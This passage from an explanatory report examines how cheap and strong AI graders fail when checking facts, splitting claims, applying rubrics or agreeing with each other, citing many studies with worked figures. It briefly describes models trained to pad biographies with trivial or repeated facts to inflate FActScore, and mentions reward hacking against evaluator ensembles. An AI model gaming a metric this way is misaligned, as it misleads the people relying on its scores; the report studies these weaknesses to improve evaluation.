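| Llama 3.1 405B, new prompt | 8.7 | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new prompt and training | 8.1 | 71.4% |

With training, the 8-billion-parameter splitter did slightly better on average than the model it had learned from. FActScore's prompt produced almost three times as many claims and the worst results. Rewarding the splitter only for the checker's accuracy led to fewer, larger claims, and on the ChatGPT responses that Hu and colleagues had used, the checker did worse than with the untrained splitter.

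The averages cover six tests, and most of the success came from short biographical texts. The checker's balanced accuracy with the trained splitter was 56.4% on the ChatGPT responses and 55.5% on the much longer Bing Chat responses. Hu and colleagues reported 56.8% for the same checker on the ChatGPT responses without splitting. The two experiments aren't identical, but there is no sign that a better splitter made this checker reliable on those texts.

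## How does splitting a task create new errors?

Splitting a task adds two steps: extracting the claims or questions, and combining the separate verdicts into one grade. Mistakes in either step can make the final grade wrong even when every verdict is right.

### One sentence, six scores

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a made-up sentence: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so two of the sentence's four claims are true. The table extends the paper's example and shows the scores a perfect checker would give the sentence after different extractions.

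| What the extractor does | Claims about Babbage | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the four claims | Mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Leaves out three claims | Mathematician | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Splits too little | French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Invents a true claim | The original four; engineer | 3 of 5 (60%) |
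| Invents a false claim | The original four; dancer | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Adds trivial claims | The original four; a person; a man | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Wanner and colleagues tested how the method used to split a text into claims affects its score. They took biographies that 12 models had each written of the same 500 people, split them with seven extraction methods, and scored the claims with FActScore's procedure. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average score from 24.1% to 35.3%.

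Most of that range came from one method, which splits sentences by their grammar and produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." The other six methods prompted a language model to split the sentences, and their averages were all between 33.0% and 35.3%. But a bad splitting method can change which system looks best. GPT-4's biographies ranked first with all six prompted methods but third with the grammar-based one, behind those by ChatGPT and a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model.

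### Claims left out and claims invented

Extractors that rarely invent claims may avoid doing so by leaving a lot out. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) measured both errors on 396 long answers by Microsoft Copilot. GPT-4o extracted claims using four methods, including Claimify, which the researchers developed. It then judged whether the source text supported each claim and how much of the checkable information the claims covered.

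| Extraction method | Claims that the source supports | Checkable information covered |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore almost never added unsupported claims, but it left out 44% of the checkable information. DnD left out the least, but about one in nine of its claims had no support in the source. An omission can raise a text's score by hiding a mistake, and an unsupported claim can lower the score for something the text never stated.

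GPT-4o judged its own extractions. The researchers labeled 80 claims by hand and disagreed with GPT-4o on five, so the gap between 99% and 97% may mean little. The differences in coverage are much larger.

Extractors can also turn opinions into claims or lose details. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes," a poor extractor might produce "The American flag is iconic," which evidence can't prove or disprove, and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes," which omits the numbers. SAFE and DnD extracted at least one claim from more than 90% of the sentences in which human annotators had found no factual claim. A checker may then mark a text down because it can't find evidence for an opinion.

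### Claims that lose their context

Suppose an article reports that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. An extractor shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations." The shorter claim looks complete, but a search might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation, and the checker would then reject an accurate report.

Metropolitansky and Larson, who give this example, tested how often missing context matters. They had GPT-4o write a fuller version of each claim, with as much context as possible, then searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. With Google searches, the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the extraction method. For another 7.9% to 9.8%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short version didn't support the fuller one. For example, the claim "Miller has been described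 as an architect" could pass on evidence about someone who designs buildings, when the source meant the architect of an immigration policy.

Lost context can also make a false claim look true. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a biography that credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A different Ann Jansson won that medal. Once the extractor separates the medal claim from the statement that she is a footballer, the claim matches evidence about the other Ann Jansson.

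One test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A small checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name, and a verdict on a true claim counted as correct only if the claim matched the right person's page. When each claim contained a single fact, accuracy was 68.7%, and the checker caught only 22.4% of the unsupported claims. The shared names make this test deliberately hard, so the error rate on ordinary texts should be lower.

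### Trivial claims that raise the score

A biography of Joe Biden could say ten times that he is a human and receive a perfect FActScore. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that the measure rewards a text for avoiding anything difficult.

Two models, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 from 2019, were trained to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. Mistral's FActScore rose from 54.0% for ordinary biographies to 83.0% with obvious facts and 78.0% with repeated ones. GPT-2 scored 82.2% with obvious facts but only 35.4% with repeated ones, seemingly because it has too few useful facts to repeat.

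Padding can also hide errors. Researchers took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and then added trivial sentences. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

### Sub-questions that miss the point

A model can also break a task into questions instead of extracting claims, and some of those questions may concern side issues. Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, tested this approach on numerical claims from the QuanTemp benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B read each claim with its evidence and labeled it true, false or conflicting, where "conflicting" means that the evidence supports only part of the claim. The model made ten attempts per claim, and the final verdict came either from a majority vote or from the attempt that a specially trained 3-billion-parameter model rated highest. The table shows F1 scores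 with and without sub-questions.

| Choice of verdict | Sub-questions | True claims | False claims | Conflicting claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 34.9 | 68.6 | 35.1 | 46.2 |
| Majority vote | Yes | 37.5 | 69.3 | 32.3 | 46.4 |
| Highest-rated attempt | No | 44.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| Highest-rated attempt | Yes | 43.8 | 76.3 | 35.2 | 51.8 |

Sub-questions made almost no difference to the average with majority voting and lowered it slightly with the trained model. Results worsened most on conflicting claims, although splitting had helped with partly true claims in the original *QuanTemp* experiments, which used smaller classifiers as graders.

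Chungkham and colleagues blame sub-questions about aspects that aren't central to the claim, but they don't report how often these occurred. They did measure a broader problem they call reasoning drift, in which a model starts with a sound analysis and then abandons it over a misread detail, and found it in about 34% of 100 sampled claims. In one case, a source confirmed that remittances to Kenya had passed 400 billion shillings in 2021, and another gave the total as 3,718 million US dollars. The model treated these amounts as conflicting, although they are about equal. A sub-question such as "Do all sources give the same figure?" would invite the same mistake.

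### True parts in a false whole

Suppose that Mike is violent toward Amy, Amy leaves Mike, and Amy later goes out with John. A story that reports these same events but puts the outing first falsely suggests that it provoked the violence.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a smooth story in the new order. Human reviewers checked 200 of the stories and found that at least 98% at every difficulty level kept the original events.

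Graders then compared the true and false summaries with the source. The table shows AUC, the chance that a grader scores a true summary above a false one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Grader | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | FActScore (single facts) | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Sentence by sentence | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Whole text | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Whole text | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 63.5% |
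| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 64.2% |

GPT-4o mini did no better than guessing when it checked facts one at a time, but reached 64.2% when it read the whole text. A stronger fact checker wouldn't help, because each fact is true. Whole-text grading was still poor, and the smallest graders gained nothing from it, so a weak grader may be unable to detect this kind of error with either method.

The whole can also be false because its parts describe different people. A biography might combine facts about Dick Hanley the swimmer with facts about Dick Hanley the footballer. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) presents a version of FActScore that accounts for shared names. Four widely used open models scored more than 10% lower on it than on the original.

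Misleading emphasis is harder to catch when claims are checked one at a time. A phone review could spend five paragraphs on the camera and half a sentence on a battery that catches fire. Each claim would be true, and readers would still get the wrong impression. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats misleading but true claims as a limit of these methods. None of the work it covers offers a rule guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

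### How small errors add up

Even with a perfect set of claims or checklist items, the way a program combines the verdicts matters. Suppose an answer meets all 20 items on a checklist, and a grader judges each item correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors. If the answer must pass every item, its chance of passing is:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The grader would reject 46% of perfect answers. If the grade were the share of items passed, the same answers would average 97%, and most would score within about 4 percentage points of that average. The table shows how the strict rule affects a second grader that is right 99% of the time.

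| Items that must all pass | Perfect answers accepted, 97% accurate grader | Perfect answers accepted, 99% accurate grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 54% | 82% |
| 40 | 30% | 67% |

The strict rule turns a small difference between graders into a large one. If their errors are independent, these two graders agree on 96% of individual items but give the same overall verdict on only 53% of perfect answers with 20 items.

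Under the strict rule, the 97% accurate grader would accept an answer that fails one of the 20 items only 1.7% of the time. Allowing one failed item raises the acceptance rate for perfect answers from 54% to 88%, but then 57% of answers with one real fault also pass. To accept 95% of perfect answers under the strict rule, the grader would need to be about 99.7% accurate on each item.

Averaging is more lenient, so it is also poor at finding a single serious fault. An answer with one fault would average 92.3%, less than 5 points below a perfect answer's average. Random errors in a single grading could easily hide that difference.

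### When more items stop helping

Random errors cancel only if they are at least partly independent. Let σ² be the variance of the error on one item, n the number of items, and ρ the correlation between the errors on any two items. The variance of the average has n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms, divided by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

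As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, but ρ remains. The next table gives the standard deviation of the average score, in percentage points, for a perfect answer. The grader is right 97% of the time, so σ² = 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291.

| Number of items | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
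| No limit | 0 | 7.6 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the average of any number of items is never more precise than the average of five independent items. Going from 20 items to 100 takes five times as much grading and reduces the average's standard deviation by only 0.6 points.

Splitting often produces items that share errors. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an extractor might draw four claims from a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins: that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, that he was a command module pilot, and that he was a pilot. These mostly repeat one fact, so a checker that confuses Collins with a namesake could get all four wrong.

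Under a strict rule, errors that tend to occur together do less harm than independent ones because they affect fewer answers. A grader whose errors always occurred together would accept 97% of perfect answers, however many items there were. The 54% figure assumes that errors are completely independent, so a real grader will usually accept between 54% and 97%.

The formula covers only random error. If a grader is too lenient on every item, the average will be too high, and adding more items won't change that.

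### Every later grader inherits the mistake

An earlier example used the claim that Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize for special relativity. Suppose the extractor keeps the claims that he published the theory and that he won the prize, but drops the false link between them. A weak grader and a strong grader will both find the remaining claims true, so they will agree completely and both miss the error.

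*The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of fact-checking, describes the same limit for evidence. A later checker can accept, downgrade or rescue the passages it receives, but however well it grades them, it can't add a passage the extractor never selected.

Omissions can also make weak graders look closer to strong ones than they are. VeriScore's claims covered about 56% of the checkable information in the Copilot answers. If the omitted information contained errors at the same rate, even a perfect grader would catch only 56% of all the errors. A weak grader that caught 90% of the errors it saw would catch 50%. The difference between the two would shrink from 10 points to 6 because neither grader would see the errors the extractor left out.

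Checklists carry the same risk, as with the model-derived criteria in the RAND tests. To find such mistakes, someone has to compare the claims or items with the original text or task. For *WiCE* (2023), a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, crowdworkers read each sentence beside its extracted claims and judged whether the claims were correct and whether they covered everything in the sentence.

### Repairs and their costs

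**Invented claims** are the easiest errors to remove, because a model can compare each claim with its source sentence and discard it if the sentence doesn't support it. When Wanner and colleagues did this, the average score with FActScore's own extraction method rose from 35.3% to 38.0%. The score for ChatGPT's biographies rose from 52.2% to 59.9%, although their text was unchanged. The comparison took 250 GPU hours, on top of 570 for extracting and checking the claims. Filtering can't restore claims that the extractor left out.

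Splitting a text into separate claims can remove context needed to check them, including which person a name refers to. Gunjal and Durrett had GPT-4 Turbo ask whether a name could refer to several people and then add only the detail needed to tell them apart, such as "the Swedish footballer". Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 74.7%, and the share of unsupported claims that the checker caught rose from 22.4% to 38.8%. With a simpler prompt that added more context, accuracy reached 76.2%, but the checker caught only 33.6% of the unsupported claims.

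Adding context takes extra calls to a strong model, and here it roughly doubled the length of the claims. It can also undo the splitting. If "the album was released in 2018" becomes "the compilation album was released in 2018," evidence that confirms the date but doesn't mention a compilation no longer supports the claim. Gunjal and Durrett estimate that two common prompts add unnecessary details of this kind to 1.7% and 9.6% of claims. Longer claims also overlap more. In *DnDScore* (2024), a duplicate filter removed more claims after a model had added context.

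Claimify leaves out unclear sentences. It first selects the checkable content, then extracts claims only if it judges that readers would agree on what the sentence means. This takes several model calls per sentence and discards the whole sentence even when part of it is clear. With Google searches, missing context changed the verdict on 11.5% of Claimify's claims, only slightly less than the 11.9% to 13.0% for the other methods.

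**Trivial and repeated claims.** Jiang and colleagues built a filter called Core, which gives each claim a weight according to how much it adds to statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists":

weight = −log P(claim, given the trivial statement)

With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely given a trivial statement has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of 3.0. If there are several trivial statements, Core uses the smallest weight. A program then selects the claims with the largest total weight such that no selected claim implies another.

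With the Core filter, the score for Mistral's biographies of obvious facts fell from 83.0% to 36.2%, and GPT-2's fell from 82.2% to 0.7%. The score for Mistral's ordinary biographies fell only 4.4 points. Small models make the comparisons, so the filter adds little computation. But the score for ordinary medical answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, so scores with and without the filter aren't comparable.

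Making more attempts at the whole claim helped more than splitting it into sub-questions. Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 of 44.8 with one attempt and 53.2 when the trained model chose among ten. Ten attempts took about ten times as much compute as one, plus the compute for rating them. Chungkham and colleagues also tested making extra attempts only on claims that seemed difficult, which was 1.8 times as efficient and reached an F1 of 53.9.

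**Lost order.** Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which separates events from descriptions, checks both and then compares the order of the events in the text with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

α is the share of the facts that are events. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. In the story about Amy, putting the outing first reverses two of the three pairs, so the order score is 1/3. If the story also contains one true description, α is 3/4 and the result is 3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.5, while FActScore would give the same story 100%.

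With GPT-4o mini, DoveScore reached an AUC of 65.3%, compared with 50.5% for FActScore. The same model reached 64.2% by reading the whole text and giving it one score. DoveScore can show whether a problem comes from the facts or their order, but it needs separate steps to extract, check and sort. If the aim is only to detect a misleading order, a single score for the whole text takes much less compute and worked almost as well.

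## What does agreement between graders fail to show?

High agreement between a weak grader and a strong one doesn't show that either is right. Both may have made the same mistake, applied a standard that misses something important, or used a wrong answer key. Agreement also depends on the answers being graded, so an agreement rate measured on answers that are easy to grade may not hold for harder ones.

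### Models make the same mistakes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study what they call false agreement, in which two graders both accept the same false claim. Its rate depends on how often each grader is wrong and on how strongly their errors are correlated:

rate of shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance.

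The formula also applies when graders choose the better of two responses, where two graders who are both wrong must agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave 400 such choices with trusted answers to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The three models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two graders that are each 92% accurate, the formula gives these results:

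| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on which the graders agree | 85% | 94% |
| Agreed verdicts that are wrong | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| One grader's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing | 92% | 40% |

When graders make the same errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A person who reviewed only the disagreements would miss about 60% of each grader's errors.

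*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. CAPA is calculated like Cohen's kappa, except that the expected agreement is what independent models with the same accuracy would reach.

Observed agreement is the chance that the models pick the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement assumes that each model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. If two models each answer 70% of ten-option questions correctly, by chance both would be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 / 9), so their expected agreement is 50%. If they actually give the same answer 80% of the time, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

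Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate graders, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

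They also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The comparison used only multiple-choice questions and doesn't show what causes the similarity. CAPA may also overstate the similarity because it treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports a similar trend, notes that some wrong answers are closer to correct, so accurate models may reasonably choose them more often.

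Cheap and expensive graders can also make the same errors. In their comparison of rubric graders, Rao and Callison-Burch selected 84 ratings on which Jev, which costs a few cents to run, was most confident and wrong. Three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, when independent errors would have produced about 50%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated it in 95%. A researcher who checked Jev against any of these models would have concluded that its most confident errors were correct. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, though, since human raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 ratings that came from several people.

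Adding graders helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. The ten graders in the main test by Hossain and colleagues had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the variance formula for correlated errors, they provide about as much information as 3.5 independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

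Choosing graders from different model families makes their errors less correlated but may not reduce the number they share. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose slightly. More independent graders are also of limited use if they are less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models, but a majority vote of 11 models from both groups was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

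### Rubrics that miss what matters

Two graders can apply a rubric identically and still learn little about which answer is better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write responses that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision and nuance. The lawyers scored the responses to some tasks with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task, and on other tasks they chose the better of two responses.

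| | Direct preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row is more impressive than the second because the researchers pooled many lawyers' judgments on each task before ranking the three levels, which cancels much of the error in single judgments. Rubric scores beat chance by much less. When the researchers compared responses from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Graders could agree on all those criteria and still not know which response was meant to be better.

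Part of the preferences' advantage may come from length, since the responses at higher levels were also longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which response was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. If none of that share reflected quality, the 66.9% in the table would fall to roughly 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. But a longer legal answer may be better because it covers more exceptions, so the true figure could be anywhere between 56% and 66.9%.

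The intended order is also an imperfect standard. One senior lawyer judged the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" response to the "good" one only 69 times out of 100. Nagl (2026) adds in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, while real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics record that coverage. The lawyers also agreed only moderately on rubric scores, so inconsistent grading probably explains some of the poor result. JudgmentBench gives good reason to check a rubric against experts' overall preferences before relying on it, but it is weaker evidence that those preferences measure legal quality better than rubrics do.

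A rubric can also penalize a correct answer that its author didn't foresee. In Nagl's example, step B arises only if the answer to question A is "yes," so a student who gives a defensible "no" never discusses B. If six of the rubric's ten points are for B, the student loses most of the marks, and every grader who follows the rubric will agree on the low score. German examination law forbids examiners from marking such an answer as wrong, and from penalizing a mistake again in later steps that follow from it. Nagl's review of legal grading, which covers work up to October 2026, found no study that had tested an AI grader on either problem.

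The closest evidence is discouraging. In a study of Thai bar exam essays that Nagl reviews, three examiners disagreed about how to grade an answer that the regulations didn't address. Of 26 AI graders, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading. In a Polish study, an AI grader had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, but gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three model-written judgments that the examiners had failed for fundamental errors, with 8 to 37 points. Nagl also cites a benchmark of Brazilian exams for judges that reports agreement of 0.98 among its AI graders but no comparison with people.

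### Why averaging can make a wrong score steadier

*Making LLM Graders Consistent*, a forum post, recommends getting steadier scores by having a model invent a dozen or two criteria, score the work on each from 1 to 10, and average the results. The criteria for a poem might include a strong first sentence and an effective conclusion. The post says that somewhat arbitrary criteria will do if the aim is consistency, but that accuracy depends on how good the criteria are.

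An invented example shows how far agreement between graders can differ from accuracy. Poem A deserves an 8 and poem B a 5, but the criteria reward conventional technique, so without random error A would score 6 and B would score 7. Each criterion score also has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The table shows the results when two graders average different numbers of criteria.

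| Criteria averaged | Chance that the two graders agree on the order | Chance that a grader ranks the better poem first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 32% |
| 5 | 75% | 15% |
| 20 | 97% | 2% |

Averaging removes random error, so the score approaches whatever the criteria measure. If the criteria had favored poem A, the same averaging would have improved both columns. Adding graders instead of criteria has the same limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that averaging can reduce errors that differ between graders, but an error they all share shifts the average without causing disagreement.

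### When the reference is wrong

If the answer key is wrong, graders who use it can agree perfectly on a wrong verdict. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Because a model grader could introduce its own errors, the researchers instead rewrote symbolic answers as numbers that could be checked directly against the experts' solutions.

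At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several problems that it had solved. Chandra and colleagues looked more closely, consulted the experts, and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in all of these cases, and its final score with web access was 49 out of 50. Any two graders comparing Astra's answers with the original key would have agreed that they didn't match, even though Astra was right. Two other questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

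Errors in an answer key mostly lower the scores of systems good enough to find the right answer, so they can hide the point at which a system overtakes the experts who wrote the key. Checking the key only when a strong system contradicts it misses any mistake that the expert and the system both make, because their answers match.

Faulty answer keys can make models' shared errors look more common than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, all or all but one of the models chose the same answer, which the key marked as incorrect. In six of those questions, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

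### Agreement depends on the material

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for grading with rubrics, gives a reason for caution about using agreement figures from one system to judge another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash graded reports by three AI research tools. Both graders marked the same 931 yes-or-no criteria for each tool and ranked the tools in the same order.

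| Tool | Score from Sonnet | Score from Flash | Identical verdicts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 82.9% | 0.654 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 77.2% | 0.497 |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 75.4% | 0.398 |

The graders agreed best on the weakest tool and worst on the strongest. Some of the drop in kappa comes from its correction for chance agreement. Both graders passed more items for the strongest tool, which raises the agreement expected by chance from about 51% to 59%. Even with 82.9% identical verdicts, the strongest tool's kappa would have been only about 0.58. The rest of the drop, from 0.58 to 0.40, occurred because the graders disagreed more often. On the criteria experts marked as most important, kappa for the strongest tool was 0.314.

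Graders probably agree more easily on obvious omissions than on subtle weaknesses in a good report. If so, agreement measured on today's systems may overstate how often graders would agree on better ones. This pattern is plausible but not established, because the evidence covers only three tools. In 75% of the disagreements, Flash passed an item that Sonnet failed, but nobody checked which grader was right.

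The verdicts available to graders also matter. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, ran a small pilot on three-part questions, some parts of which the supplied reference material didn't cover. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to decide whether a response answered each part from the material, correctly held back, or made something up. In the first round, Mohammadi and the model agreed on 28 of 30 parts (kappa = 0.89). Both disagreements involved a correct answer with an unsupported claim added, a case the rubric didn't mention.

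Mohammadi created a separate verdict for such answers, and in the next round agreement fell to 18 of 30, with a kappa of 0.45. The earlier figure was high partly because graders didn't have to make the hardest distinction. For example, the material might say that many job sites prohibit bots, while the response flatly says that bots aren't allowed. Clearer rules raised kappa to 0.52 with Haiku and 0.61 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each round used a different sample of 30 parts, and the same person labeled all of them, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

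The human labels weren't fully reliable either. Of the 12 disagreements in the second round, Mohammadi attributed five to the human, three to the model and four to borderline cases. The choice of grader also affected the main result. Haiku graded Claude Haiku 4.5 as handling 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B as handling 44%. When Sonnet graded the same responses, the figures were 30% and 32%, which is no clear difference.

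### Agreement can also come from skill

The best graders often reach the right verdict where it is known independently, so agreement between graders does not have to come mostly from shared errors. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons labeled for objective correctness. It also used MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences.

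| Grader | Agreement on JudgeBench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Kappa on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.841 | 0.511 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.6% | 0.372 | 0.376 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.283 | 0.465 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 65.6% | 0.271 | 0.392 |

JudgeBench's labels don't depend on anyone's taste, so the best graders' verdicts there must reflect skill. The weak graders did badly on it, even though some looked nearly as good as the strong ones on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A test based on preferences can therefore make a weak grader seem like an adequate substitute for a strong one even when the weak grader can't tell which answer is correct.

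Human graders also disagree with each other, so a model shouldn't need to agree with them perfectly. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had an intraclass correlation of only 0.58 with the others'. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each script on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades were 6.47 points apart on average. A model that disagrees with one examiner may therefore be no worse than a second examiner. The average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96, but even that high reliability doesn't show that the grades measure legal skill.

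Human disagreement doesn't explain everything, however. Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven sets of multi-level ratings in their comparison. For essays by English learners, agreement (quadratic weighted kappa) was 0.38 among the AI graders, 0.18 between them and the labels, and 0.50 among the human raters. The human raters put 36% of the ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each put no more than about 4% there. The human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. On another set, answers to questions from Reddit, the AI graders agreed with the labels slightly better than the human raters did (0.46 compared with 0.39).

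### Telling shared skill from shared error

The most direct evidence of graders' skill comes from their accuracy on items whose answers were established independently of them, such as by a program, a proof or a measurement. Comparing the number of errors they share on these items with the number expected if their errors were independent shows how much their agreement overstates that skill. Reviewers would need to check a random sample of agreed verdicts as well as the disagreements, because shared errors appear only among the agreed ones. They should also recheck the answer key when many capable models contradict it.

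Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues show graders a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one is true, so a grader that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and two graders that both do so share an error.

Suppose two graders judge 100 pairs, each made up of a true claim and a false one that contradicts it, and both graders accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. These contradictions prove that the graders share an error on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other four, at least one grader accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and the verdicts alone don't reveal that mistake. In tests with 15 open models, contradictions accounted for between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, after the researchers corrected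 for the models' tendency to say yes. Counting contradictions works worst on consistent graders, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

The researchers also trained a detector to find the remaining shared errors from the models' internal activations. On claims from the datasets it had trained on, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement about 82% of the time. On datasets it hadn't seen, this fell to between 64% and 66% (guessing would give 50%). The signs of a shared error seem to depend partly on the subject, so trusted labels from one kind of task may help little with another. For work such as the exam essays that no grader separated, trusted labels are also difficult to get, because someone has to establish which essays are better without relying on the graders under test.

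## How can a cheap grader be tested and its errors corrected?

A few hundred outputs with trusted labels are usually enough to find a cheap grader's main weaknesses and to correct the average scores it gives. These labels can't correct individual verdicts, so outputs with uncertain verdicts still have to go to a stronger grader or a person. If the graded system is right at least as often as the grader, a cheap grader can at best halve the number of expert labels needed to measure that system.

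### Build a gold set with rare and hard cases

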